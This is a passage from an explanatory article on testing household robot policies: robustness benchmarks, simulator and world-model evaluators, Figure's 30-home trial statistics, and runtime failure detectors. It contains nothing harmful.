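Clutter and position need separate tests because they involve different assumptions. Several of the VLAs performed well with extra objects but much worse when the target had moved, so they could handle clutter and still rely on the soup being in its usual place.

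Covering a camera is another quick test. Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera and left the wrist camera working. Three VLAs still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts, but success fell to almost zero when both cameras were black. Reliance on the wrist camera may explain why some policies tolerate poor light, since that camera is so close to the object that its view changes less.

Chen and colleagues group changes by where they enter the system: the images, the instruction, the robot's reported joint and hand positions, the movement commands or the surroundings. This grouping suits a robot with a full inventory, because a tester can match each group to a connection between models. A delayed command, for example, belongs to the connection between the policy and the controller.

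### High scores that hide fragility

LIBERO scores have become too high to distinguish the best policies. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not been peer reviewed, lists several models scoring above 98%. But a LIBERO test uses the same tasks as the training data, with the objects in nearly the same places. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that a policy can therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

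LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The table compares OpenVLA-OFT with the policies described in *RoboSeed* (2026) and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026). All three were trained on standard LIBERO but not on the altered versions. Researchers call this a zero-shot test, although the training covered the basic tasks.

| Success rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT | RoboSeed's policy | MachEmbodied-U0 |
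|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus, total | 69.6 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 60.8 | 75.7 |
| Sensor noise | 75.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| Light | 88.7 | 94.9 | 97.6 |
| Wording | 79.5 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| Background | 93.3 | 94.1 | 81.9 |

The newer policies are clearly better, and *StellaVLA* (2026) reports a still higher total of 85.1%. Even so, a policy that fails 1% of standard tasks can fail 17% of altered ones. Standard LIBERO scores can also understate progress. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues changed how they trained a policy called FastWAM. Its LIBERO score rose only from 97.0% to 98.2%, while its score on a sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 55.3% to 64.5%.

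A total score can also mislead a buyer. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) scores 69.2% overall, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT, but has nearly the opposite weaknesses. It scores 77.2% when the camera moves and only 53.5% when the light changes. The total also depends on the mix of tests. *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,599 versions with a changed camera and 1,076 with a changed background. For an owner with a fixed camera and big windows, the score for changed light is more useful than the total.

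#### When objects move or the task changes

In LIBERO-PRO's harsher tests, Zhou and colleagues swapped the positions of objects or asked for a different task in a familiar scene, and policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO often fell to zero. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, a policy still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood, and it picked up a can of soup when they put one there instead.

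The table includes PatchWAM, a policy from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and a reasoning model from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026). π0.5 is a successor to π0, the policy in the shortcut-learning experiment.

| Success rate (%) | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
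| π0.5 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
| PatchWAM | 80.8 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning model | 60.2 | 73.3 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

The reasoning model does much worse than π0.5 in the first two columns and much better in the last two. Its results are more promising for a home, where people rarely leave a cup in the same place twice, but it still fails four times in ten.

Other recent systems have also improved on moved objects and different tasks. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 45% on these two kinds of test, against 11% for π0.5. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) report 55% for their company's policy, from a single training run. They trained it on LIBERO demonstrations in which they had randomized the positions of objects and furniture. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes and debugs a separate program for each task instead of using a VLA. The best programs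 succeeded 99.2% of the time on ten tasks with moved objects, after an average of 51 minutes and $18 in computing costs per task.

The figures for different tasks depend on which instruction the tester gave the policy. Singh and Kanjilal report that π0.5 averages 1% on the public leaderboard but 26% in an independent test that, like their own, took its instructions from the altered task files. They also show how to check whether a policy uses a particular input. Their policy receives a list of object positions as well as camera images. When they shuffled the positions and left the images correct, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy was relying on the list.

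### Testing whether the policy uses the instruction

A policy can pass a rewording test by ignoring the instruction. Fei and colleagues checked for this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it did about as well as before because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. When they changed the target, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policy usually went for the original object. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that a robot given the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" still picked up the salad dressing.

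Wording does sometimes affect the policy, though. When Chen and colleagues added distracting content to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept less than 1% of its normal success, compared with about 65% under other changes to the wording. Five of the seven VLAs in that study did far better. OpenVLA-OFT may respond to unusual text without processing its meaning, or the results may differ because the studies used different set-ups.

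An owner can run a simple version of these tests with a mug and a sponge on the counter. The robot should pick up the mug when told "pick up the mug" or "get me the thing for coffee", and the sponge when told "pick up the sponge". If the command is nonsense, it should stay still or ask what the person meant. A robot that picks up the mug all four times passes the rewording test but fails the other two.

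### Faults in the robot's own set-up

The same method can test the robot's hardware. Cui and colleagues left the tasks unchanged and altered 11 features of the set-up, such as the camera mounts and the strength of each movement, at five levels. Across eight VLAs, average success fell from 93% to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. Moving the main camera lowered success the most.

Training on altered images helps with only some of these faults. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, its success with a changed camera view rose from 56% to 93%. But wrong calibration between camera and arm leaves the images unchanged and sends each movement off at an angle. Cui and colleagues found that a version with this kind of extra training succeeded 66% of the time with that fault, compared with 67% for the ordinary version. X-VLA,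 which outputs target positions instead of small relative movements, stayed at 97%, perhaps because it can keep correcting towards the same target.

Studies of the same policy can also produce different results. Cui and colleagues completely corrupted the hand position reported to OpenVLA-OFT, and the policy still succeeded 97% of the time on one group of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the reported hand position was one of the most harmful changes, reducing the seven VLAs' success rates to an average of 39% of normal. Differences in the checkpoints, the noise or the connecting software could explain the different results.

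### Combined changes

A new home changes many conditions at once, so a robot that passes each test separately may still fail there. Fei and colleagues tested whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects predict. Let s₀ be the success rate with no changes, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If the changes have independent effects, then

s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

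Suppose a robot succeeds 97% of the time normally, 80% in dim light and 70% on a cluttered counter. If the two changes affect success independently, it should succeed about 58% of the time on a cluttered counter in dim light (0.80 × 0.70 / 0.97). If it manages only 40%, the combination causes extra failures. Fei and colleagues tested six changes in pairs on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success rates were consistently lower than they would be if the changes acted independently.

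*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of rollouts with each of several single changes, but in 9% to 13% when the researchers combined the changes. The low scores are suspicious because the benchmark has eight test tasks, and most of these scores are close to 12.5%, which a policy would get by always succeeding at one task and failing the other seven. The combinations may have made seven of the tasks impossible, or nearly so, for any policy.

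Testing every combination of factors takes too long in a home. Seven factors make 21 pairs, and 20 rollouts of each pair would be 420 rollouts, or 14 hours at two minutes each. It makes more sense to test pairs that occur together, such as evening light and a counter full of dinner plates.

Changes during a task need their own tests. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the researchers moved the destination before the start, but only 29% when they moved it partway through. When they changed the camera instead, it succeeded 6% of the time if the change came before the start and 61% if it came during the task. A tester should therefore sometimes move the cup while the robot is reaching for it. Pausing after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five policies tested, but lowered it by 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT. "Pause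 and look again" could therefore be a useful response in the register, but it needs testing too.

### Simulated and predicted environments

The LIBERO studies ran hundreds of thousands of rollouts, more than any household could. Cui and colleagues alone ran 881,500. At one minute per rollout, a real robot would need about 20 months of non-stop work to do the same. Makers therefore have a strong reason to use one of the several substitutes for real trials.

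A physics simulator, such as the one LIBERO runs in, uses the shapes, weights and friction of objects to calculate how they move. An engineer can also scan a real home and load it into a simulator. The scan gives the rooms the right shape and appearance, but someone still has to estimate properties it doesn't measure, such as how hard a drawer is to pull or how much the bin weighs. A learned world model doesn't need these estimates, because it predicts the next images from recordings of earlier movements.

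#### How to measure agreement with reality

The people who build these tools check them by testing the same policies in reality. Rank correlation measures whether both tests put the policies in the same order. Absolute error measures how far apart the success rates are. These example numbers show why both matter:

| Checkpoint | Real success | Simulated success | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
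| A | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| B | 55% | 82% | 27 points |
| C | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| D | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

A common rank correlation is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of checkpoints and d is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. The order is the same in both tests, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1, the highest possible value. If the simulator had swapped B and C, ρ would be 0.8. The average absolute error is still 24 points. The simulator correctly picks D as the best checkpoint, but an owner who expected D to fail once in 20 attempts would see it fail once in five.

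Song and colleagues report correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 between simulated and real results for simulators matched to a particular robot and scene, and 0.5 to 0.7 for unmatched ones. These correlations measure how closely the results follow a straight line, so they can be high even when the absolute error is large. Song and colleagues took the figures from the simulators' makers and did not repeat the tests.

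Even a well-matched simulator is reliable for only some policies. SimplerEnv copies two specific robot set-ups, and its results agreed well with real trials of the policies its makers tested. But it can't test policies that use a wrist camera, and Song and colleagues cite later work in which it failed to predict how well newer general-purpose VLAs performed.

#### How 1X compares checkpoints

1X uses a world model to compare checkpoints of Redwood, NEO's policy. The model predicts the next images and whether the task will succeed. Every checkpoint can start from the same real camera images, including images of a situation where an earlier checkpoint failed.

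In one test, 1X compared policies that received the robot's joint positions with policies that didn't. It ran real trials only for the checkpoints predicted to perform best and worst, and their real order matched the predictions. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the extremes are the easiest checkpoints to rank, and a maker often has to choose between two good ones.

The company also claims that a world model with 70% accuracy can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. This is plausible, but it takes many predictions. Suppose the world model is wrong 30% of the time, whether the real rollout succeeds or fails. A policy with a real success rate p then has a predicted rate of

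0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

If two policies really succeed 80% and 65% of the time, their predicted success rates would be 62% and 56%. The predicted rates are in the right order, but both are too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 6. With that smaller gap, picking the better policy 90% of the time would take roughly 230 predicted rollouts of each.

This works only if the world model makes the same errors for both policies. Suppose it counts 30% of the better policy's failures as successes but 50% of the weaker policy's, perhaps because it fails to predict that some cups will slip at the last moment. The predicted success rate is then 63% for the weaker policy and 62% for the better one. Running more predicted rollouts would only make 1X more confident in the wrong choice.

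#### When the evaluator meets an unfamiliar home

1X argues that testing every policy physically in all the situations a home can present would take several lifetimes. But the world model it uses to evaluate policies has assumptions of its own, which may fail in the same homes as the policy's. With too little training data, the world model treated an air fryer and its tray as one solid piece, so the whole appliance slid off the counter when the robot pulled the tray. It also made poor predictions about a plant it hadn't seen in training. If a family owns an unusual kettle, the policy and the world model may both have failed to learn how its lid opens, and the world model could predict success where the real robot would fail.

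More data can fix specific gaps, as it did for the air fryer, but the maker has to know about them first. An evaluator therefore needs its own row in the assumption register, listing the robot, rooms, objects and tasks for which someone has compared it with real trials.

Within that range, the maker can reasonably use simulated results to rank two versions if the gap between their scores is larger than the evaluator's past errors in comparing similar versions. The maker should also run some real trials, including some of versions with similar scores. After a change to the cameras, the controller or the type of policy, the maker should make a new comparison, since the change could affect the evaluator's errors for one version more than for the other.

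Estimating a robot's success rate in a particular home takes stronger evidence than comparing two checkpoints, because the absolute error has to be small in that home. If a new checkpoint beats the old one by 12 points in a well-matched simulator, 1X would have good reason to try it on real robots, but an owner who wants to know how often the robot will drop a cup still needs results from real kitchens.

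## Testing in homes the robot has never seen

A maker can't test its robot in a buyer's kitchen before selling it, but it can test the robot in a sample of other unfamiliar homes and use the results to estimate how well it will do elsewhere. The value of that estimate depends on how the maker picked the homes, ran the attempts and counted the successes.

### How to design a home trial

A sound trial follows six rules. Most of them stop a maker from raising its score, even by accident, without improving the robot.

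1. Choose the test homes and objects in advance and keep them out of the training data. If the policy learned from recordings of a particular dishwasher, its success with that dishwasher is weak evidence about others.
2. Freeze the checkpoint before the first attempt. A maker that tries several checkpoints in the test homes and reports the best one is partly reporting luck. If ten checkpoints each succeed half the time and get 40 attempts each, the best of them will score about 62% on average.
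3. Write down what counts as success, including a time limit. Otherwise the scorer has to decide whether a crooked towel counts after watching the robot fold it.
4. Count every human intervention as a failure. If a tester catches a falling cup, the robot would have broken it in an empty kitchen.
5. When comparing two policies, hide from the scorers which one is running. Someone who expects the new policy to win may be kinder to its crooked towels.
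6. Report every attempt, with the home, the result and the cause of any failure. A maker that leaves out the attempts with a "bad start" will get a better score.

The trial should also include attempts in a home from the training data. Suppose a robot makes the bed in 60% of attempts in unfamiliar homes. If it succeeds in 95% of attempts in the familiar home, unfamiliarity explains most of the failures. If it succeeds in only 62% there, it is unreliable in both, and training on recordings from more homes may not help much.

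### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure's September 2026 trial of Helix 2.5 is a good case to judge by these rules. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and linked to the original account on Figure's site, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Park's Korean write-up, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), reproduces the counts from Figure's chart. The comparison policy had the same design and chore training, but was not pretrained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour.

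| Chore | What counted as success | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
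| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policy without pretraining, though its own counts come to 8.3%. The difference is too small to matter.

Figure says it followed most of the rules. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the company fixed the scoring rules before testing. The robot had at most one minute per toy and three minutes per towel, and the corners of a folded towel had to be within an inch of each other. Figure set the test objects aside beforehand, and an AI model and then a person checked that none appeared in the recordings used to teach the chores. The company didn't use results from the test homes to choose or adjust a checkpoint. If someone had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure.

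To avoid tidy starting positions, Figure also had staff scatter the toys over floors, sofas and tables, drop the towels without controlling their creases, and mess up the bedding. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an article in 腾讯科技, the technology news service of the Chinese company Tencent, each attempt had its own starting arrangement, and the reset conditions were the same for both policies.

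The scoring was blind, but this probably did less to prevent bias than it would have if the policies had performed more similarly. One policy failed more than nine times in ten, so anyone who watched a few attempts could have guessed which one was running.

The reporting is harder to check. Figure published totals for each chore and about four hours of video. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which folding four towels took more than five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel attempts alone would take over seven hours, so the video can't show every attempt at normal speed. In the tidying demonstration, a person hands the robot its basket. A trial can allow this if it is in the written rules, but the score then applies to a robot with a helper in the room.

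No one outside Figure appears to have repeated the trial or audited its records. An independent observer who chose the homes and recorded the scores would have strengthened the evidence more than another four hours of video would.

#### What the comparison shows

The gap between the two policies is the best-supported result. Both ran in the same 30 homes after the same training on the chores, so a cramped bedroom should have hurt both, and a difference of 48 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. However, the comparison policy had no pretraining, and as Rivière and Denain noted, every leading company working on hard household tasks now uses some. The result therefore shows that pretraining on Index is much better than no pretraining, but not that Index is better than the VLM from which Helix 02 started.

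Figure has not reported testing Helix 2.5 in a familiar home. The closest substitute is a comparison with a Helix 02 policy for the same chore, trained on recordings from the place where Figure tested it. In unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched that policy's success rate with half as much training data for the chore. General unreliability may therefore be a bigger problem than unfamiliar homes, at least for that chore. But the models also differ in pretraining, so only testing Helix 2.5 in one of its training homes could settle the question.

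极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site GeekPark, covers the criticism that followed and quotes two roboticists. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems himself, argued that Figure's numbers prove that imitation learning doesn't generalise. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time in every home, including the ones it trained in, would not meet that definition, even though its success rate doesn't drop in new homes.

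Tony Zhao, who runs the rival household-robot company Sunday, pointed out that a robot has to be reliable as well as general. With a 56% success rate, Helix 2.5 would leave a family to finish nearly half the chores. Rivière and Denain estimate that a large consumer market would open up if a robot could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability.

### What "zero-shot" meant

In Figure's trial, the homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already taught it each chore using recordings made elsewhere. The trial therefore gives no evidence of whether the robot could do a chore it was not trained on, such as cleaning the bath.

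Pretraining also included people doing chores. Infobae reports that none of the three test chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, which Figure presents as evidence that the dataset didn't favour them. But 1.90% of a dataset this large can be a lot of practice. In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Леви gives the latest growth rate as 35 minutes of video a second. At that rate, 1.90% of one day's video is about 960 hours.

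The check for familiar objects, as Infobae describes it, covered only the recordings for the three chores. Someone may well have filmed the same brand of towel for Index. "Never seen" is therefore too strong a description of the objects, though such an overlap wouldn't make the trial unfair, since any popular towel will turn up in a collection that large.

Other companies use "zero-shot" differently. Physical Intelligence applies it to its π0.7 model when a robot does a task and the model's training data included no recordings of that type of robot doing it. A buyer who reads about "zero-shot laundry folding" should ask whether the home, the clothes, the robot's body or the chore was new.

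### π0.5 and π0.7 in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested robots in new homes more than a year before Figure did. Its *π0.5* (2025) presented a VLA for a robot with arms on a mobile base. The company had the robot do chores, such as cleaning a kitchen and making a bed, in homes that were not in the training data. The robot received a general instruction, such as putting the dishes in the sink, and divided the work into smaller steps itself. The company scored these long chores by the share of steps completed.

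*Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*, a third-party summary, reports that the three test homes were all rentals in San Francisco and that performance levelled off after about 100 training environments. If this is right, recordings from more homes of the same kind would add little, and the remaining failures would need a different fix, such as better hands or more practice recovering from mistakes. Tests in these three rentals can't show whether the same limit applies to other kinds of homes, such as farmhouses.

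Physical Intelligence also measured what each part of the training data contributed by retraining the model without it. The table gives the percentage of requests that the robot followed, meaning it went for the right thing, and the percentage it completed. "Unfamiliar" means the requests were outside the training distribution.

| Training data | Followed, familiar | Completed, familiar | Followed, unfamiliar |
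|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 |
| Without web images and text | 86 | 82 | 80 |
| Without the older data from other types of robot | 74 | 67 | 67 |
| Without data from fixed robots in many other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 |

Data from other homes mattered most, even though it came from stationary robots. Without it, the robot followed only a third of the unfamiliar requests. The web data made almost no difference to familiar requests but a clear difference to unfamiliar ones, so a maker that tested only familiar requests would have concluded that it didn't need the web data. The full model did better on unfamiliar requests than on familiar ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar requests were easier in some other way, so the figures are best compared within a column.

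Figure studied the effect of more data differently, by training four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and measuring how well each predicted the robot's next movement. The error fell steadily, and Figure used the smaller runs to forecast the largest model's error to within 0.54% of the total change. But 1X found that this kind of error typically doesn't track success in the real world, so a buyer can't use the forecast to estimate how much more data Figure needs to get from 56% to 90%.

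π0.7 attempts a harder kind of transfer. Rivière and Denain noted in February 2026 that even for laundry and tidying, robots had yet to cope with new appliance controls or with unexpected states such as dried food on a plate. Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7 can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar places, including tasks of several stages with kitchen appliances. The company trained it on prompts that could contain detailed directions and generated pictures of intermediate goals, as well as the name of the task. A trial of π0.7 should therefore record the full prompt. A robot that operates an unfamiliar air fryer when told to "cook the chips" has done more than one that somebody talked through every button.

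### Whole-task scores and partial credit

Figure's 56% can't be compared with a progress score for π0.5 because the two measure different things. Figure gave no credit for an attempt that succeeded with 13 of 14 toys, which would earn 93% under a score based on completed steps.

The effect grows with the number of items. If a robot puts each toy away with probability q, and the toys are independent, it clears all 14 with probability q¹⁴. The same calculation can be run backwards from Figure's results:

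| Chore | Items that must all succeed | Whole-task success | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 40% | 94% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 67% | 91% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 62% | 89% |

Tidying has the lowest score of the three chores, but the robot may handle individual items best when tidying. The real figures will differ, because the robot forfeits all the remaining items after a single safety intervention.

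A progress score can't be converted into a whole-task score without the results of each attempt. Suppose the task is to put five plates in the sink. A robot that moves four plates every time averages 80% progress but never finishes, so its whole-task score is 0%. A robot that moves all five in 80% of attempts and none in the rest also averages 80% progress, but its whole-task score is 80%. An owner would much prefer the second robot but couldn't tell which it was from the average progress scores alone.

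The same problem arises when two makers both count only complete successes. Sunday reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing this with Figure's 62%, because each of Sunday's attempts was one garment, while each of Figure's was four towels and a basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. That is still far above 62%, but the fabrics, rooms and rules also differed.

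### How precise the 56% is

If the 420 attempts were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. With p = 0.564 and n = 420, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 52% and 61%. For a single chore with 140 attempts, the margin is about 8 points. The robot was therefore clearly worse at toys than at towels, but its lead at beds over towels could be chance.

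The attempts were not independent, because many took place in the same home. If a bedroom has too little space beside the bed, the robot may fail there every time, and the fifth failure adds little to what the first one showed. Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation, r. At 0, the home makes no difference. At 1, every attempt in a home ends the same way. The variance then grows by a factor called the design effect:

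1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of attempts per home, which averages 14 in Figure's trial (140 attempts at a chore can't be split evenly among 30 homes). If r is 0.2, for example, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.2 = 3.6, so the 420 attempts give about as much information as 117 independent ones. The margin grows by a factor of √3.6, from 4.7 to 9 points, and the plausible range becomes 47% to 65%.

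The correlation for this trial could be higher or lower than 0.2, and calculating it would require the results for each home. 极客公园 reports that the robot succeeded at least once in all 30 homes. This is only weak evidence that success rates varied little between homes, because in a standard model of that variation, it would happen about 70% of the time even with a correlation of 0.2.

More homes reduce the margin much more than further attempts in the same homes:

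| Homes | Attempts per home | Total attempts | Margin (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | 9.0 points |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | 8.5 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.9 points |
| 60 | 14 | 840 | 6.4 points |
| 105 | 4 | 420 | 6.0 points |

Figure could have cut its margin of error by a third by spreading the same 420 attempts over 105 homes, though renting and travelling to that many homes would have cost more. With three test homes, as reported for π0.5, the margin at this correlation would be at least 25 points, however many attempts the robot made.

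These margins apply to the average over many homes. The uncertainty is larger for the one home a buyer cares about. With a correlation of 0.2 and an average of 56%, the success rates of individual homes would have a standard deviation of about 22 points. One buyer's robot might finish 34% of its chores and another's 78%, even if neither robot is faulty. Testing in more homes would not reduce this variation, though results broken down by type of home might help buyers guess whether their robot will do better or worse than average.

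### Accidents too rare to appear in a trial

A trial of a few hundred attempts can measure how often a robot finishes a chore, but it can't show that serious accidents are rare enough. Suppose a robot makes n attempts without hurting anyone. If the true chance of an injury is p per attempt, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

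(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. After 420 attempts without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3/420, or one in 140. At that rate, a family that used the robot three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year, would have about eight injuries in a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a maker would need 30,000 attempts without an injury, or more than 70 trials the size of Figure's.

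If a danger comes from something in the home, such as a glass coffee table, repeated attempts in homes without one add no evidence about it. The attempts are not independent, so the sample size is the 30 homes. Even with no failures in any of them, the danger could still exist in up to about 10% of homes.

A supervised trial can also make the robot look safer than it is. If a tester stops the robot just before its elbow hits a lamp, the accident count stays at zero. For this calculation, the maker should count such interventions as accidents unless the recording shows that the robot would have stopped by itself. Counting one accident in n attempts instead of none raises the upper limit on the accident rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

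### What short trials leave out

Tests in rented homes don't show how the robot copes when a toddler takes toys back out of the basket it is filling. Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a robot used every day would have to handle safely. Figure didn't design any of its chores to test these. Makers have good reason to keep children out of early trials, but this means the 56% applies to homes without children. Before any family takes part, a maker can test some of the same situations with a remote-controlled toy dog or a child-sized dummy.

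A visit of a day or so also can't show whether a robot's performance declines over time. A policy's success rate in a home could start at 90% and fall to 75% months later, and its maker would have no record of the decline unless the trial lasted that long. Keeping a few robots in homes for six months would measure this better than making many more short visits.

The 9-point margin accounts for chance in which homes the maker picked. It assumes a random sample of the homes the result is meant to cover, but Figure picked rentals in one prosperous region. 极客公园's reporter thought the result was a real advance but felt that the videos looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Rentals tend to have clear floors and few belongings, so a cluttered family house or a small flat with dark hallways could be much harder for the robot. Renting 300 more homes of the same kind would shrink the margin but would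 not reduce the error from testing only that kind of home.

A maker can deal with this by deciding in advance which kinds of home matter and testing some of each. With the same 30 homes, it could choose ten with young children's belongings everywhere, ten small flats, and ten homes of older people with walking frames and rugs. Each group's result would have a margin of about 16 points, too wide to distinguish a 50% success rate from 60%. But the results would still show if the robot could make the bed in most of the small flats but hardly ever in homes where a walking frame stands beside the bed.

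## Detecting failure while the robot is working

A home trial estimates how often a robot fails, but an owner also needs to know whether the current attempt is going wrong. A failure detector is a separate program that monitors a running policy and warns when the task is failing or about to fail. Most detectors compute a score each time the policy plans its next movements and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the robot is carrying a cup to the dishwasher, a rising score might mean the cup has begun to slip.

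A detector can miss a failure, or it can raise a false alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, so neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much on its own.

### What a detector can measure

#### Unfamiliar inputs

One sign that a robot may be failing is that its current input differs from the inputs in earlier successful runs. In FAIL-Detect, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared detectors that learn only from successful runs. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two best of these both used a trained network to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

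One of them, random network distillation, uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network that engineers train to copy its output on data from successful rollouts. The score for an input x is the squared difference between the two outputs:

score = ‖copy(x) − original(x)‖²

The copy is accurate for familiar inputs and usually poor for inputs unlike the training data. LogpZO, the other detector, uses a network that turns familiar inputs into random numbers clustered around zero. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce numbers far from zero, which gives them a high score.

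These detectors can miss failures in familiar scenes, such as a wet cup slipping out of the gripper on the usual counter. They can also raise an alarm only because something is new. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), two simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared images with earlier ones raised an alarm in every rollout, including the successful ones. After a house move, a detector like this might raise alarms throughout the new kitchen, even when the robot is working correctly.

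#### Successive plans that disagree

Policies that output movements in chunks often carry out only the first part of a chunk before they plan again. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, and in a successful rollout they usually agree. If they keep disagreeing, for example because the policy switches between passing a glass on the left and on the right, the robot may hit the glass.

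Agia's detector STAC measures this disagreement. Two single plans can differ by chance, because the policy chooses at random among several good options. STAC therefore has the policy generate many plans each time and measures the distance D between the old set and the new one for the moments they share. The score is the running total:

score = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ

The total rises after one large change of plan, and also after slight jitter that goes on for a long time.

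Generating so many plans is slow. STAC's original tests used 256 at each step. Gu and colleagues found that generating even ten plans took π0 1.5 times as long as generating one, and took π0-FAST, a related VLA, 2.2 times as long.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, avoid this cost by using only the plan that the policy has already made. They compute two numbers:

disagreement = average of (new − old)² over the movements that both plans cover

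size = √(sum of the squares of all movements in the new plan)

Suppose the old plan was to move the hand forward 2, 2 and 2 cm in the next three steps, and the new plan is 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4 cm. The disagreement is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.7, and the size is √61, or about 7.8. The size is included because big corrections often come before a failure. A small network converts the two numbers, the time elapsed and a description of the task into a probability of failure. This takes about 3 milliseconds, but the network must be trained on failed rollouts as well as successful ones.

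A policy can also be consistently wrong, for example by carrying the cup smoothly to the bin. In simulated tests where the robots mostly stalled or drifted off course, STAC caught only 44% of failures.

#### The policy's internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Gu and colleagues found that a VLA's activations during failures often resemble each other, even across different tasks. Their detector, SAFE, passes the activations at each step through a small network that outputs a number p between 0 and 1. In one version, the score is the running total:

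score = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ

Training SAFE requires both successful and failed rollouts, but a person only has to label how each one ended, not when it went wrong. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. It may miss kinds of failure that its training examples didn't include.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use activations without any failure data. They measure how far the current activations f are from their average μ in the policy's training data:

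distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Σ describes how much each activation normally varies and how the activations vary together. For a single activation, the formula reduces to (f − μ)² divided by the variance. If an activation averages 5, a value of 6 scores 4 when the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 when it is 2. The policy has a set of activations for each movement in its plan, and the detector uses the largest distance among these sets.

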